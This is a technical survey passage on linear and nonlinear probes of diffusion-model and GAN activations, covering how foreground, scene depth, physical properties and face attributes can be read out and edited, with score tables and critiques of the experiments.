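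### The scores and the untrained network

| Activations | Denoising step | Foreground (Dice, higher is better) | Scene depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Untrained copy, best layer | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Image autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

At the last step, the probes on the U-Net's decoder layers averaged a Dice of 0.85, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.74. Even probes on 32 × 32 grids picked out people's limbs and the legs of chairs. The depth error of 0.47 is about half the best error on the untrained network, so the squared error is roughly a quarter as large.

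The untrained network is a weak baseline for the foreground, because labelling every pixel as foreground gives a Dice above 0.30 whenever the object fills more than 18% of the frame. Many of these objects were probably larger than that. When the researchers later shifted the masks by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions, the median Dice between the shifted and original masks was still 0.46. A square would have to fill about 40% of the frame to overlap its shifted copy that much, and labelling every pixel as foreground would score 0.58 on such a square. But that labelling would reach 0.85 only if objects filled about three quarters of the frame, so the main result still holds.

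The depth errors for six of the layers allow an unusually clean comparison, because the third encoder block and the second decoder block have the same grid and the same number of channels:

| Block | Grid | RMSE of each layer at step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder block 3 | 16 × 16 | 0.559, 0.519 |
| Bottleneck | 8 × 8 | 0.594 |
| Decoder block 2 | 16 × 16 | 0.474, 0.485, 0.522 |

Two of the three decoder layers score higher than both encoder layers, and the third scores about the same as the better encoder layer. Size can't explain this difference, so scene depth seems easier to read from the decoder than from the encoder. The bottleneck's poor score is harder to interpret because each of its cells covers 64 × 64 pixels.

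The U-Net's convolutional layers generally gave weaker results than its self-attention layers. Their scores began to improve only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, small enough for a 3 × 3 filter to cover a large part of the picture. Chen and colleagues infer that estimating depth requires information from the whole image, which self-attention provides at any grid size.

### Why step 5 matters

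Most of the improvement came in the first five steps. By step 5, a third of the way through, the foreground score was within 0.01 of its final value. Yet a person could make out almost nothing in pictures decoded from the noisy latents at these early steps. In one example, the probe outlined the object at step 2. In another, it captured the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS failed on the decoded pictures until step 11.

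At step 5, the probe predicts where the object will be before the image has formed. This is a stronger result than the same score at step 15, when the latent is nearly clean and the network could be responding to an object that is already there.

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this early timing. It reports that about 20% of the way through generation, the denoising network's activations already show a coherent layout, although the latent is still noisy. The small nonlinear probes it attaches to the network at that point predict a quality score for the whole picture, so they do not test scene depth.

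### A fairer baseline for the early steps

The failure of TRACER and MiDaS on early pictures is weak evidence that the layout is missing from the noisy latent. Both networks were trained on clear images without this kind of noise, while each linear probe was trained on activations from the same step at which it was tested. A fair comparison would train a probe on the noisy latents of step 5 to predict the final mask.

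The autoencoder comes closest to this among the published comparisons. Chen and colleagues passed the same noisy latents through it and fitted linear probes to its self-attention layer. At step 5, the foreground probe scored 0.15, compared with 0.84 for Stable Diffusion. But the autoencoder was also trained on clean images, so noise may disrupt its activations. A better baseline would be a small network that takes the noisy latent directly and can combine information from distant locations, since a linear probe on the latent would have just four numbers per cell.

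In principle, that network could succeed, because the sampler used here adds no fresh noise between steps. The starting noise and the prompt together determine the finished picture, much as a latent code does in a GAN. How hard it is to extract that information from the start remains an open question.

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, found that pure noise contains some information about where objects will appear in the generated picture. They took 20,000 samples of starting noise and generated a picture from each with 25 prompts, five for each of five objects, such as a bear or a sports ball. They used an ordinary object detector to locate the objects in the pictures, then trained a second detector to predict those locations from the starting noise alone, without running the diffusion model.

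For sports balls, the second detector reached a mean average precision of 0.325, counting a predicted box as correct if its IoU with the true one was at least 0.5. A detector trained with the boxes shuffled among the noise samples scored 0.201, which it could achieve by learning only where balls usually appear. A standard detector scores 0.596 on real photographs, so the noise gives some information about position, but not all of it. When the detector also had to name the object, precision fell to 0.091, so the noise gives little information about the object's identity.

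Ban and colleagues also pasted influential patches into new locations in different noise samples. An object tended to appear at the new location, more often than with newly drawn noise of the same mean and variance. The prompt can work against this influence. When prompts asked for an object on the right, 63.5% of pictures had it there if the noise also favoured the right. If the noise favoured the left, 35.0% had the object on the right and 32.5% on the left.

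So part of the layout that Chen's probes decode at step 5 could probably have been decoded from the noise before step 1. The two scores measure different things, so comparing them can't show how large that part is. The probes do show that by step 5, when the latent itself still looks like static, the denoising network has converted information from the noise and prompt into a form that a weighted sum can decode.

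Chen and colleagues decoded the noisy latent instead of $\hat x_0$, the generator's current estimate of the finished picture, which also exaggerates the contrast. In the early steps, $\hat x_0$ is blurred but much clearer than the noisy latent. If it already shows a blurred figure at step 5, the inner layers must represent the figure's position somehow, and the probe's success is less surprising. Running TRACER and MiDaS on $\hat x_0$ would show how much earlier depth and foreground appear in the internal layers than in the network's output.

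### Moving the foreground

A probe could be accurate even if later layers ignore the information it detects. To test whether they use it, Chen and colleagues tried to move the object by changing only the activations, keeping the weights, prompt, starting noise and random seed the same.

They began by shifting the original foreground mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, five times for each of the 371 test pictures. This gave 1,855 target masks. They then generated each picture again and intervened in these steps:

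1. Stop the generator at a chosen self-attention layer and apply that layer's frozen probe.
2. Compute how the probe's loss against the shifted mask depends on each activation.
3. Adjust the activations, not the probe, and repeat until the probe predicts the shifted mask.
4. Put the adjusted activations back and let the generator continue to the next layer.

For a single cell of the feature map, the second step has a simple form. Let $p$ be the probe's foreground probability, $y$ the target (1 for foreground and 0 for background), and $w_f$ and $w_b$ the probe's two rows of weights. Leaving out the interpolation, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the activation vector $h$ is

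$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,(w_f - w_b).$$

Moving against the gradient pushes the activations along $w_f - w_b$ where the target is foreground, because $p - y$ is negative there, and in the opposite direction where the target is background. The line of movement is the same in every cell, but the distance varies.

The researchers applied the gradient with Adam, an optimiser that divides each channel's step by the size of its past gradients. Because the gradient in a cell always points along the same line, this rescaling moves every channel by nearly the same amount, regardless of its probe weight. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, the resulting direction has a cosine of about 0.8 with the probe's direction. The edit therefore moves along the probe's direction but also has a sizeable component perpendicular to it.

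To move the foreground object, they edited the decoder's nine self-attention layers during the first five denoising steps. Editing more steps made almost no difference, and editing only late steps could not move the object. To change scene depth, they shifted the whole depth map, filled the resulting gap with the values at its edge, and edited all 16 layers during the first three steps.

TRACER and MiDaS then labelled the new pictures:

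| Target | Original picture against target | Edited picture against target |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted foreground mask (median Dice) | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Shifted depth map (median RMSE) | 1.02 | 0.63 |

Editing the activations raised the median overlap (IoU) with the shifted mask from 0.30 to 0.53, so the generator typically drew the object closer to the new position. Later computations therefore respond to these activations in the way the probe predicts. This is better evidence that the generator uses the activations than any score on held-out pictures.

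A smaller experiment tested whether distance varies continuously. The researchers copied an object's depth values to another part of the depth map, and a second object appeared there. As they increased its distance, it moved further into the background and in some pictures became blurred, as a distant object would in a photograph. In one example it also became smaller, but they had shrunk its outline in the target depth map to keep the perspective correct, so the change in size is not independent evidence. They made these targets by hand and reported no scores for them.

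### What else the edits may have changed

The scores measure only whether the foreground or the depth map ended up in the right place, so a different object in the requested position would get a perfect score. The aim was to move the object without changing the rest of the picture's meaning, and the published examples appear to do this, including a sequence of a motorbike moving across the frame. But Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the edited picture still showed the same object, the background changed, or the picture's quality fell.

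The comparison also lacks an edit of equal size in a random direction. Such an edit probably would not match the 0.69, because it would be unlikely to move an object to one particular place. But it would show how much disturbing nine layers over five steps changes a picture. Without it, we can't separate the effect of the probe's direction from general damage to the picture.

The experiment also does not show that the unedited generator relies on this direction alone. The edits change many layers to match one mask, which is a stronger and more consistent influence than a single layer normally has. Other directions may also carry the object's position, just as a GAN still produced windows when its main window channel was inactive. An experiment that removed only the probe's direction would show whether the generator can position the object without it.

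The foreground mask shows where something prominent belongs but not its three-dimensional shape, so the depth intervention is the better test of scene geometry. Its error of 0.63, compared with 1.02, is a clear improvement but still far from a match.

### Shadows, materials and other physical properties

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested seven physical properties of scenes using annotated photographs. Instead of maps, they used yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions, such as whether a shadow belongs to a given person or whether two surfaces are made of the same material.

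They added noise to a photograph, ran Stable Diffusion once with an empty prompt, and averaged the activations over eight draws of noise. Averaging the feature map over each region then gave one vector per region, $v_A$ and $v_B$. A linear support vector machine answered the question from one of two inputs:

$$|v_A - v_B| \quad\text{or}\quad v_A - v_B$$

The absolute difference suits questions such as "are A and B the same material?", because swapping the regions doesn't change the answer. Swapping them reverses the answer to "is A further away than B?", so the plain difference suits questions of that kind.

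For each property, the researchers trained a probe on 400 photographs and used another 100 to choose the best combination of U-Net layer, out of eight, and timestep, sampled every 20 steps. They then tested that combination on between 160 and 1,000 new photographs. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50%. They did the same with DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabelled images; OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and VQGAN, an older generator that produces an image piece by piece.

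| Property | Best timestep | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 360 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Perpendicular planes | 160 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Same material | 20 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| One object supports the other | 120 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Shadow belongs to object | 160 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Same object, split by something in front | 180 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
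| Which region is further away | 60 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |

The second decoder stage, counted from the bottleneck, was the best layer for all seven properties. This matches the block that gave Chen and colleagues their lowest errors among the small grids. The best noise level varied by property but was always in the less noisy part of the range. It was lowest for material, perhaps because noise destroys texture first.

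A high score here may not require an understanding of geometry. In a photograph of a room, the lower of two regions is usually nearer, and a shadow usually touches the object that casts it. Feature maps can encode position, as Tritrong and colleagues found when a network learned to locate meaningless shapes on StyleGAN2's faces. Zhan and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing but not with a classifier given only the regions' positions. They also left out depth pairs in which the farther region was less than 1.2 times as far away as the nearer one. Even OpenCLIP scored 99.2 on the remaining pairs, so the depth question barely separates good networks from mediocre ones.

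Perpendicular planes provide better evidence, because it is hard to tell from position alone whether a tabletop and a wall meet at right angles. Stable Diffusion leads OpenCLIP by 14 points here, which suggests that its activations carry information about which way surfaces face.

Among the other properties, the probes did worst on material and occlusion, in both Stable Diffusion and DINOv2. Either the networks represent these properties poorly or a linear probe on the difference between two averages is too simple to find them. Zhan and colleagues saw related errors in images that Stable Diffusion had filled in, such as a cat that was given a new tail instead of being joined to its existing one. These errors suggest that the model does represent the properties poorly, although a few examples aren't enough to confirm it.

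These probes were run on existing photographs, so they can't show that the generator represents shadows or support relations before drawing them. Zhan and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations.

### Depth in real units

Zhan's comparison tests only which region is further away. In *CleanDIFT*, Stracke, Baumann and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes to estimate the distance at each location in NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs with measured depth. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the RMSE was 0.469 at the best timestep, 299, compared with 0.344 for DINOv2 and 0.541 for OpenCLIP. The similarity between 0.469 and Chen's 0.47 is a coincidence, since Chen's labels have no fixed unit.

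Part of the error comes from the noise the method adds to each photograph. Stracke and colleagues showed that this noise accounts for a substantial share of the variation in the activations. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to reproduce the original's activations from clean photographs, which lowered the error to 0.444. This closed only a fifth of the gap between Stable Diffusion and DINOv2, so noise is not the main reason for the gap.

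*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested both scene depth and surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. It also ranked DINOv2 first and Stable Diffusion second, but described the two as close. Several independent tests have thus found usable geometry in Stable Diffusion's activations. Their results also suggest that a network that can't generate images, such as DINOv2, may contain at least as much.

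### Surface normals and depth in StyleGAN

GANs encode geometry too. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found a way to make a StyleGAN of bedroom scenes output a depth map in place of a picture. They did not train a probe on its feature maps. Instead, they added a fixed offset $d_c$ to the latent code that each layer receives:

$$G(w^+ + d_c) \approx \text{the map of property } c \text{ for } G(w^+)$$

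Here $w^+$ is the set of codes, one for each layer, and $c$ can be depth, normals, albedo (the colour of a surface without the effects of light) or shading (the light that falls on it). The offset for each property is the same for every picture. To find it, the researchers generated about 2,000 scenes, labelled them with existing networks, and used gradient descent to reduce the average absolute difference between StyleGAN's output and the labels. About 200 scenes were often enough, and the generator's weights stayed fixed.

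StyleGAN's depth maps had an average error of 0.1019 against labels from ZoeDepth, a depth estimator. Four other depth networks differed from ZoeDepth by 0.1237 to 0.1390. StyleGAN had an advantage over these networks because the search had fitted its offset to ZoeDepth's labels, so its lower error doesn't show that it estimates depth better. For surface normals, StyleGAN's angular error was 0.1216, higher than the 0.0736 to 0.0763 of the networks it was compared with.

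The albedo and shading results can be checked without a labelling network, because in a simple model of light a picture equals its albedo multiplied by its shading. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the albedo and shading offsets separately, yet in their examples, multiplying the two outputs reproduced the picture more closely than multiplying the outputs of the network that had supplied the labels.

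One risk of this method is that a flexible generator might produce any map someone asks for. As a control, the researchers searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the picture, but found none. However, a swap, unlike a depth map, requires moving information across the whole image. A harder test would have been a property that keeps everything in place but is unrelated to the scene.

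They also relit 214 scenes in 16 ways by adding a second offset. Lighting shouldn't affect a surface's orientation, but the normals from existing networks changed by an average of 8 degrees, much more than StyleGAN's. One would expect this if the generator represents lighting and shape separately, though the offset for normals might instead suppress the effect of the relighting.

The results qualify Chen's explanation for the weak convolutional layers, because StyleGAN's convolutions can produce a depth map for the whole scene without self-attention. Self-attention may therefore not be necessary for representing depth, even if it is where depth is easiest to read in Stable Diffusion. Bhattad's offsets make StyleGAN output a depth map instead of a picture, so they can't show whether StyleGAN relies on that map when it generates a picture.

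*Generative Models: What Do They Know?* (2023) extended the search to StyleGAN-XL, VQGAN and Stable Diffusion. It used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen network, and recovered surface normals, depth, albedo and shading from almost all the models it tested. The added weights change the generator's computations, so they may have learned part of the result from the labels.

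### Newer generators

Recent tests have moved to diffusion transformers and video generators. A video generator must keep a scene consistent as the camera moves, so representing distance is more useful to it than to an image generator. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, froze several video generators and trained the same small transformer on each one's activations to predict depth, three-dimensional positions and camera movement. A separate reconstruction network, VGGT, supplied the labels.

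They added two reference points. DINOv2 processed each frame separately, so it had no information about movement. Fast3R is a network trained directly on three-dimensional reconstruction. The figures are depth errors, and lower is better:

| Source of the activations | Single objects | Large scenes |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX (video generator) | 0.231 | 0.608 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (video generator) | 0.196 | 0.445 |
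| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 0.151 | 0.323 |
| DINOv2 | 0.209 | 0.534 |
| Fast3R | 0.145 | 0.514 |

WAN2.1-14B nearly matched Fast3R on objects and clearly beat it on large scenes, which came from a dataset Fast3R had not trained on. Enlarging WAN2.1 from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters cut the error in 3D positions by 23%, but enlarging CogVideoX from 2 to 5 billion raised it by 2%. Huang and colleagues suspect that WAN's additional training data explains the difference.

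King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with Google DeepMind's Veo 3. In *Gen4U*, they read scene depth from the model's frozen activations with an average relative error of 7.5% on videos of indoor scenes, compared with 8.4% for the best earlier result from a frozen video network. The best activations were about 80% of the way through the network, at a noise level of 30%. Huang and colleagues also found that some noise was better than none, but their best layers were near the middle.

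Both studies used nonlinear probes for depth. King and colleagues trained one with about 23 million parameters, and Huang's has four transformer blocks with separate output networks on top. Probes like these can do much of the computation themselves. The large differences between generators show that the activations matter, but the scores can't establish that newer models encode scene depth linearly, as Stable Diffusion v1 did.

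Most recent evidence for still images comes from generators that researchers have adapted. *Edit2Perceive* (2025) fine-tuned FLUX.1, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, and FLUX.1 Kontext, its image-editing version, to output depth maps. On NYUv2, the average relative error was 5.3% for FLUX.1 and 4.4% for Kontext, which also did better on surface normals. Learning to change one thing in a picture while preserving the rest may improve how a model represents geometry, but fine-tuning alters the weights, so these errors don't measure how much geometric information the models contained beforehand.

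*StitchEdit* (2026) reads scene depth from an image editor's layers through a small adapter, then uses gradients to find the layers where the depth information is compatible with editing. It also cites earlier work in which generators did not use depth information supplied from outside unless their training forced them to. A network can evidently have depth information without using it to draw the picture, which is why Chen's intervention matters more than the probe scores. None of these studies of newer generators repeats that intervention, so the causal result still comes only from a 2022 U-Net.

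## Faces and objects across U-Net blocks and noise levels

In Stable Diffusion, a linear probe can outline the foreground a third of the way through generation, and scene depth is easier to read from the decoder than from the encoder. To find out where and when probes can detect faces and objects, researchers fit one probe for every combination of U-Net block and noise level. They can then compare accuracy across blocks at a fixed noise level (a layer profile) or across noise levels within a single block.

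Each cell of the grid has its own probe, trained from scratch. The grid therefore shows where a probe can easily detect a concept, but high scores in two cells don't mean that the U-Net encodes the concept the same way in both cells.

### The first grid

In 2021, Baranchuk and colleagues probed two diffusion models, one trained on pictures of horses and the other on portraits, across decoder blocks and noise levels. People labelled photographs pixel by pixel, using 21 classes for the horse pictures (such as mane, hoof and saddle) and 34 for the faces (including nostrils and eyelashes). The researchers added noise to the photographs, ran the network once on each, and trained small nonlinear probes on each of the 18 decoder blocks. Each probe had 20 photographs for training and 20 for testing. They left out the encoder because the U-Net's shortcuts carry the encoder's feature maps into the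 decoder.

Blocks in the middle of the decoder gave the best mean IoU at every noise level. Scores were highest at low noise, and the activations were mostly uninformative at high noise.

Large classes became readable at higher noise levels than small ones. The middle blocks scored highest for both, but blocks near the bottleneck did relatively better on large classes and blocks near the output did relatively better on small ones.

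Averaging accounts for at least part of the size effect. Suppose a patch differs from its surroundings by 1, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. At timestep 600 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the image has a weight of 0.16 and the noise a weight of 0.99, so the difference shrinks to 0.16 and can't be detected from any single pixel. Averaging over $n \times n$ pixels divides the noise by $n$. Over a 32 × 32 patch, the noise falls to 0.03, a fifth of the difference. Over a 4 × 4 patch, it is still 0.25, more than the difference, so a network can detect a large feature such as a horse's flank at a noise level that hides a small one such as its eye.

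Baranchuk and colleagues also grouped the face model's activations into five clusters without labels. Clusters from block 6, counting from the bottleneck, covered broad regions. Those from block 12 separated fine parts of the face but divided the picture less meaningfully at a coarse level. At timestep 800, the clusters hardly matched the photographs.

At timestep 800, the image's weight is only 0.04, so the noise has destroyed most of the evidence of the horse. This explains the failure at high noise better than the researchers' suggestion that the picture's overall structure has not yet emerged at that stage. Their explanation holds for generation, but this experiment added noise to photographs that already contained the horse.

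### Face parts and objects, compared with GANs

To segment new photographs, Baranchuk and colleagues combined five decoder blocks at timesteps 50, 150 and 250, which gave 8,448 numbers per pixel. As in DatasetGAN, ten small networks voted on each pixel's class. They compared this with several alternatives, all trained on between 20 and 40 labelled images. The scores are mean IoU in percent:

| Source of the segmentation | Bedrooms | Faces | Cats | Horses |
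|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion activations | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| Activations of a masked autoencoder | 45.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| Segmenter trained on labelled diffusion images | 47.9 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
| Segmenter trained on labelled GAN images | 31.3 | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| StyleGAN2 activations after inversion | 13.9 | 51.7 | 21.4 | 17.7 |

The two segmenter rows give the fairest comparison between generators because only the generator changes. The diffusion model scores much higher on bedrooms, cats and horses, but not on faces, where GANs already produced good images. Its advantage may come as much from better images as from better activations.

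The masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing patches of photographs, came within 0.3 points of the diffusion model on faces. Training to generate whole images therefore doesn't seem necessary for a network's activations to separate face parts.

Doubling the probes' width or number of layers changed the bedroom and face scores by at most 0.2 points, so the probes were large enough. Baranchuk and colleagues did not try linear probes. Their grid therefore shows where a small nonlinear network can extract information about parts, which is a weaker finding than Xu and Zheng's for GANs.

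A grid also covers only the activations chosen for it, so the "best block" in a published grid is the best of those tested. *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* points out that earlier comparisons skipped many candidates, including the queries and keys inside attention layers. Testing every candidate would take too long, so the paper first discards clearly inferior ones by inspection, then measures the rest. The activations it selects outperform earlier selections on several tasks.

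### Forty-five human concepts in Stable Diffusion

In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) tested 45 properties that matter when people judge how similar things are. The properties come from a dataset of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, who looked at three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. Earlier researchers had fitted 45 numbers to each of the 1,854 pictures to account for the choices, then named the property each number measured by looking at the pictures that scored high on it.

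Linhardt and colleagues compressed each picture, added noise, ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 without a description, and averaged each block's feature map over all locations. They then predicted the 45 numbers by ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. The score is the share of variance that the prediction explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2}$$

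where $y_n$ is the true value for picture $n$, $\hat y_n$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

At a noise level of 20%, most of the concepts were easiest to detect at the second up-sampling block. The same decoder stage did best for all seven physical properties in the study by Zhan and colleagues. Red, green and yellow were exceptions and scored better in shallower blocks, which have finer grids. In StyleGAN, too, the layers with the finest grids control colour.

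Most concepts stayed about equally readable up to 40% noise and became less readable beyond that. Here, 40% noise means 40% of the way through the noising timesteps. At that point, Stable Diffusion's usual schedule gives the image a weight of 0.65 and the noise a weight of 0.76, so the decline begins soon after the noise outweighs the image.

Linhardt and colleagues also tested the activations without fitting a probe. In each set of three pictures, they found the two whose activation vectors pointed in the most similar directions and counted the third as the model's odd one out. At Stable Diffusion 2.1's best block, this choice matched the human one 43.3% of the time. Guessing gives 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 67.2%, so the model achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over guessing.

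Agreement rose considerably when a linear transformation was fitted first, but it stayed below that of networks trained to match images with captions. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion may not represent these concepts linearly. The comparison without the transformation is weak evidence for this, because channels unrelated to the concepts also affect the angle between two vectors. The result with the transformation is better evidence, because the fit could have suppressed those channels.

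Supplying a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" kept the agreement nearly constant across noise levels. But the prompt names the object, so at high noise the activations can reflect the text instead of the picture.

### Directions in the bottleneck

Researchers have most often looked for directions that change a face in the bottleneck, although it did not have the best scores in Linhardt's grid. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, called the bottleneck's activations "h-space". They chose the bottleneck because no shortcut feeds into it and its spatial grid is the smallest in the network. In their 256-pixel models, it has 8 × 8 locations and 512 channels.

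They used models that each generate one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches. To edit a photograph, they first ran the sampler backwards from it. This procedure, DDIM inversion, produces a noisy image from which the ordinary sampler recovers nearly the same photograph. They then ran the sampler forwards while adding a shift $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck activations $h_t$.

Their sampler combines two quantities at every step, the current guess at the finished picture and the predicted noise. Kwon and colleagues apply the shift only to the first:

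$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0(h_t + \Delta h_t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon(h_t)$$

They argue that shifting both terms would have no effect because the changes cancel. At timestep 500 on Ho's schedule, a change of $\delta$ in the predicted noise changes the first term by $-0.965\,\delta$ and the second by $0.959\,\delta$, which leaves about $-0.005\,\delta$. But the unedited prediction goes through the same near-cancellation and still produces the whole picture over a thousand steps, so the cancellation should weaken an edit without ruling it out. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) supports this, finding that an ordinary sampler with a larger shift produces very similar edits.

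Kwon and colleagues found the directions using CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, rather than probes. They trained the shift until the change in the picture matched the change from one caption to another, such as "face" to "smiling face". A direction trained this way necessarily affects the picture, but it may not be the one a linear probe is meant to find, along which smiling and unsmiling faces normally differ.

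### What the shifts do to a face

The shift that made one person smile also made others smile. Scaling it up strengthened the smile, and reversing it changed the expression in the opposite direction, although the training had never included reversed shifts. Adding together the shifts for "young" and "sad" produced a younger, sadder face. Kwon and colleagues needed to apply the smile shift only from the start of generation to timestep 513, and a single shift averaged over those steps worked nearly as well as a separate one for each step.

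They also shifted the bottleneck in random directions, by the same length as the smile shift. The faces stayed realistic and changed only slightly, so a shift of that length in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the smile. Chen's intervention on foreground position lacked this control.

Most of this evidence is example pictures. In a survey of 80 people, respondents chose the bottleneck edits as the more natural smile or sad expression 88% of the time, but the alternative was DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole generator. The bottleneck edits rarely changed the overall style or objects in the background.

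Kwon and colleagues repeated the training at other U-Net layers and judged the results by eye. The first six layers produced hardly any visible change. The layers next to the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and layers further into the decoder produced severe artifacts. Evidently, a layer where concepts are easy to detect can still be a bad place to edit them. Skip connections may be part of the reason, because they carry unedited activations past the bottleneck, but the fine detail they supply can conflict with a change made in the decoder.

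Researchers were still building on this method in 2026. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) uses the same split sampler, while *RemEdit* (2026) questions whether linearity explains why bottleneck edits are so stable. Although a trained direction can work at all timesteps, *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) describes activations taken directly from the bottleneck as noisy and inconsistent between timesteps.

### Linear classifiers for gender, race and eyeglasses

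Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, trained linear probes on the bottleneck activations of a face generator, one for each of about 50 denoising steps. They obtained the activations by DDIM inversion. For gender and race, they used CLIP to select the 1,000 photographs that best matched a caption such as "a male" and the 1,000 that matched it worst. For eyeglasses, they used human labels.

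Average accuracy over the steps was 92.1% for the linear probe, 90.8% for a small convolutional network and 95.2% for a larger nonlinear network. A linear gender probe trained on only 500 photographs exceeded 90% at most steps. Selecting clear cases probably helped, as it did for Shen's probes on GAN codes.

High accuracy at noisy steps need not contradict Baranchuk's grid, because the two studies prepared their inputs differently. Baranchuk added random noise, which erases information about a photograph. The other study used DDIM inversion, which preserves nearly all of that information, since the sampler can recover the photograph from the result. An inverted photograph at a noisy step resembles an early stage of generation, when the starting noise already determines much of the picture.

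The linear probes have about 65,000 weights at each step, enough to give each of the two outputs a weight for every channel at every location. Unlike a probe on an averaged feature map, they can use a feature's position, which helps considerably with portraits that all have the face in the centre.

Parihar and colleagues then used the probes to balance the generated faces. At each step, they generate a batch of faces together, add up the probe's predictions, and adjust the bottleneck activations to bring the total closer to an even split. Separate classifiers judged the finished faces. The figures measure the distance from an even split, so lower is better:

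| Method | Gender | Race | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.178 | 0.334 | 0.251 |
| Kwon's shifts | 0.001 | 0.214 | 0.330 |
| Probe, with a fixed target for each face | 0.113 | 0.184 | 0.118 |
| Probe, with a target for the whole batch | 0.049 | 0.113 | 0.014 |

Using the probe to guide generation across a batch brought all three attributes closer to balance. Kwon's shifts balanced gender almost perfectly and had the best FID, but Parihar and colleagues saw obvious artifacts in the faces. Kwon's method also failed to add eyeglasses.

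A fixed target for each face worked less well because some faces are hard to change. When the researchers pushed female faces towards male, those near the classifier's boundary changed convincingly, while those far from it became distorted. Shen's GAN edits also broke down far from the boundary. A target for the whole batch can be met mostly by changing the borderline faces.

These interventions show that the decoder responds to the probe's direction, but like Chen's edits, they don't show that unedited generation depends on that direction alone.

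### Attributes during text-to-image generation

The face probes did not transfer to Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Parihar and colleagues had to train new ones on 10,000 pictures the model generated from the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". Steering with these probes reduced the gender imbalance in pictures of doctors from 0.355 to 0.015, and in pictures of firefighters from 0.235 to 0.093.

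The training labels come from the prompts, so a probe could score well by detecting the word "male" in the activations. The results for doctors ease this concern, because the steering worked even though that prompt doesn't mention gender.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained linear classifiers for gender, age and race on the bottleneck activations of pictures generated by a face generator and by Stable Diffusion. Accuracy rose as the picture neared completion. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) extended the gender classifiers to Stable Diffusion XL, and to Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it used the middle transformer block because these models have no U-Net bottleneck.

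Without using probes, *Critical windows* (2024) examined when Stable Diffusion 2.1 determines a person's gender during generation. It took 200 of the model's pictures of laboratory technicians, added noise for a chosen number of timesteps out of 100, and let the model remove it. After 80 timesteps of noise, the person's gender stayed the same in over 80% of the pictures. After 84, it stayed the same in only about half, as expected by chance. This suggests that gender becomes fixed between about 16% and 20% of the way through generation, at least for this prompt.

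### Why a little noise helps and more hurts

The fall in accuracy at high noise follows from the loss of information. Suppose two classes differ along one dimension, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Adding noise at level $t$ moves the centres to $\pm\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mu$, while the spread within each class stays at $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)} = 1$. The best possible accuracy is then

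$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\mu\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\mu = 2$ on Ho's schedule, that is 98% for the clean image, 93% at timestep 250, 71% at timestep 500 and 53% at timestep 800. *Critical windows* develops a more general theory of this kind, based on when noise makes two groups of pictures indistinguishable.

Noise only removes information from the image, so this ceiling is highest with no noise and can't explain why accuracy often peaks at a little noise. The peak must come from what the network computes at different noise levels.

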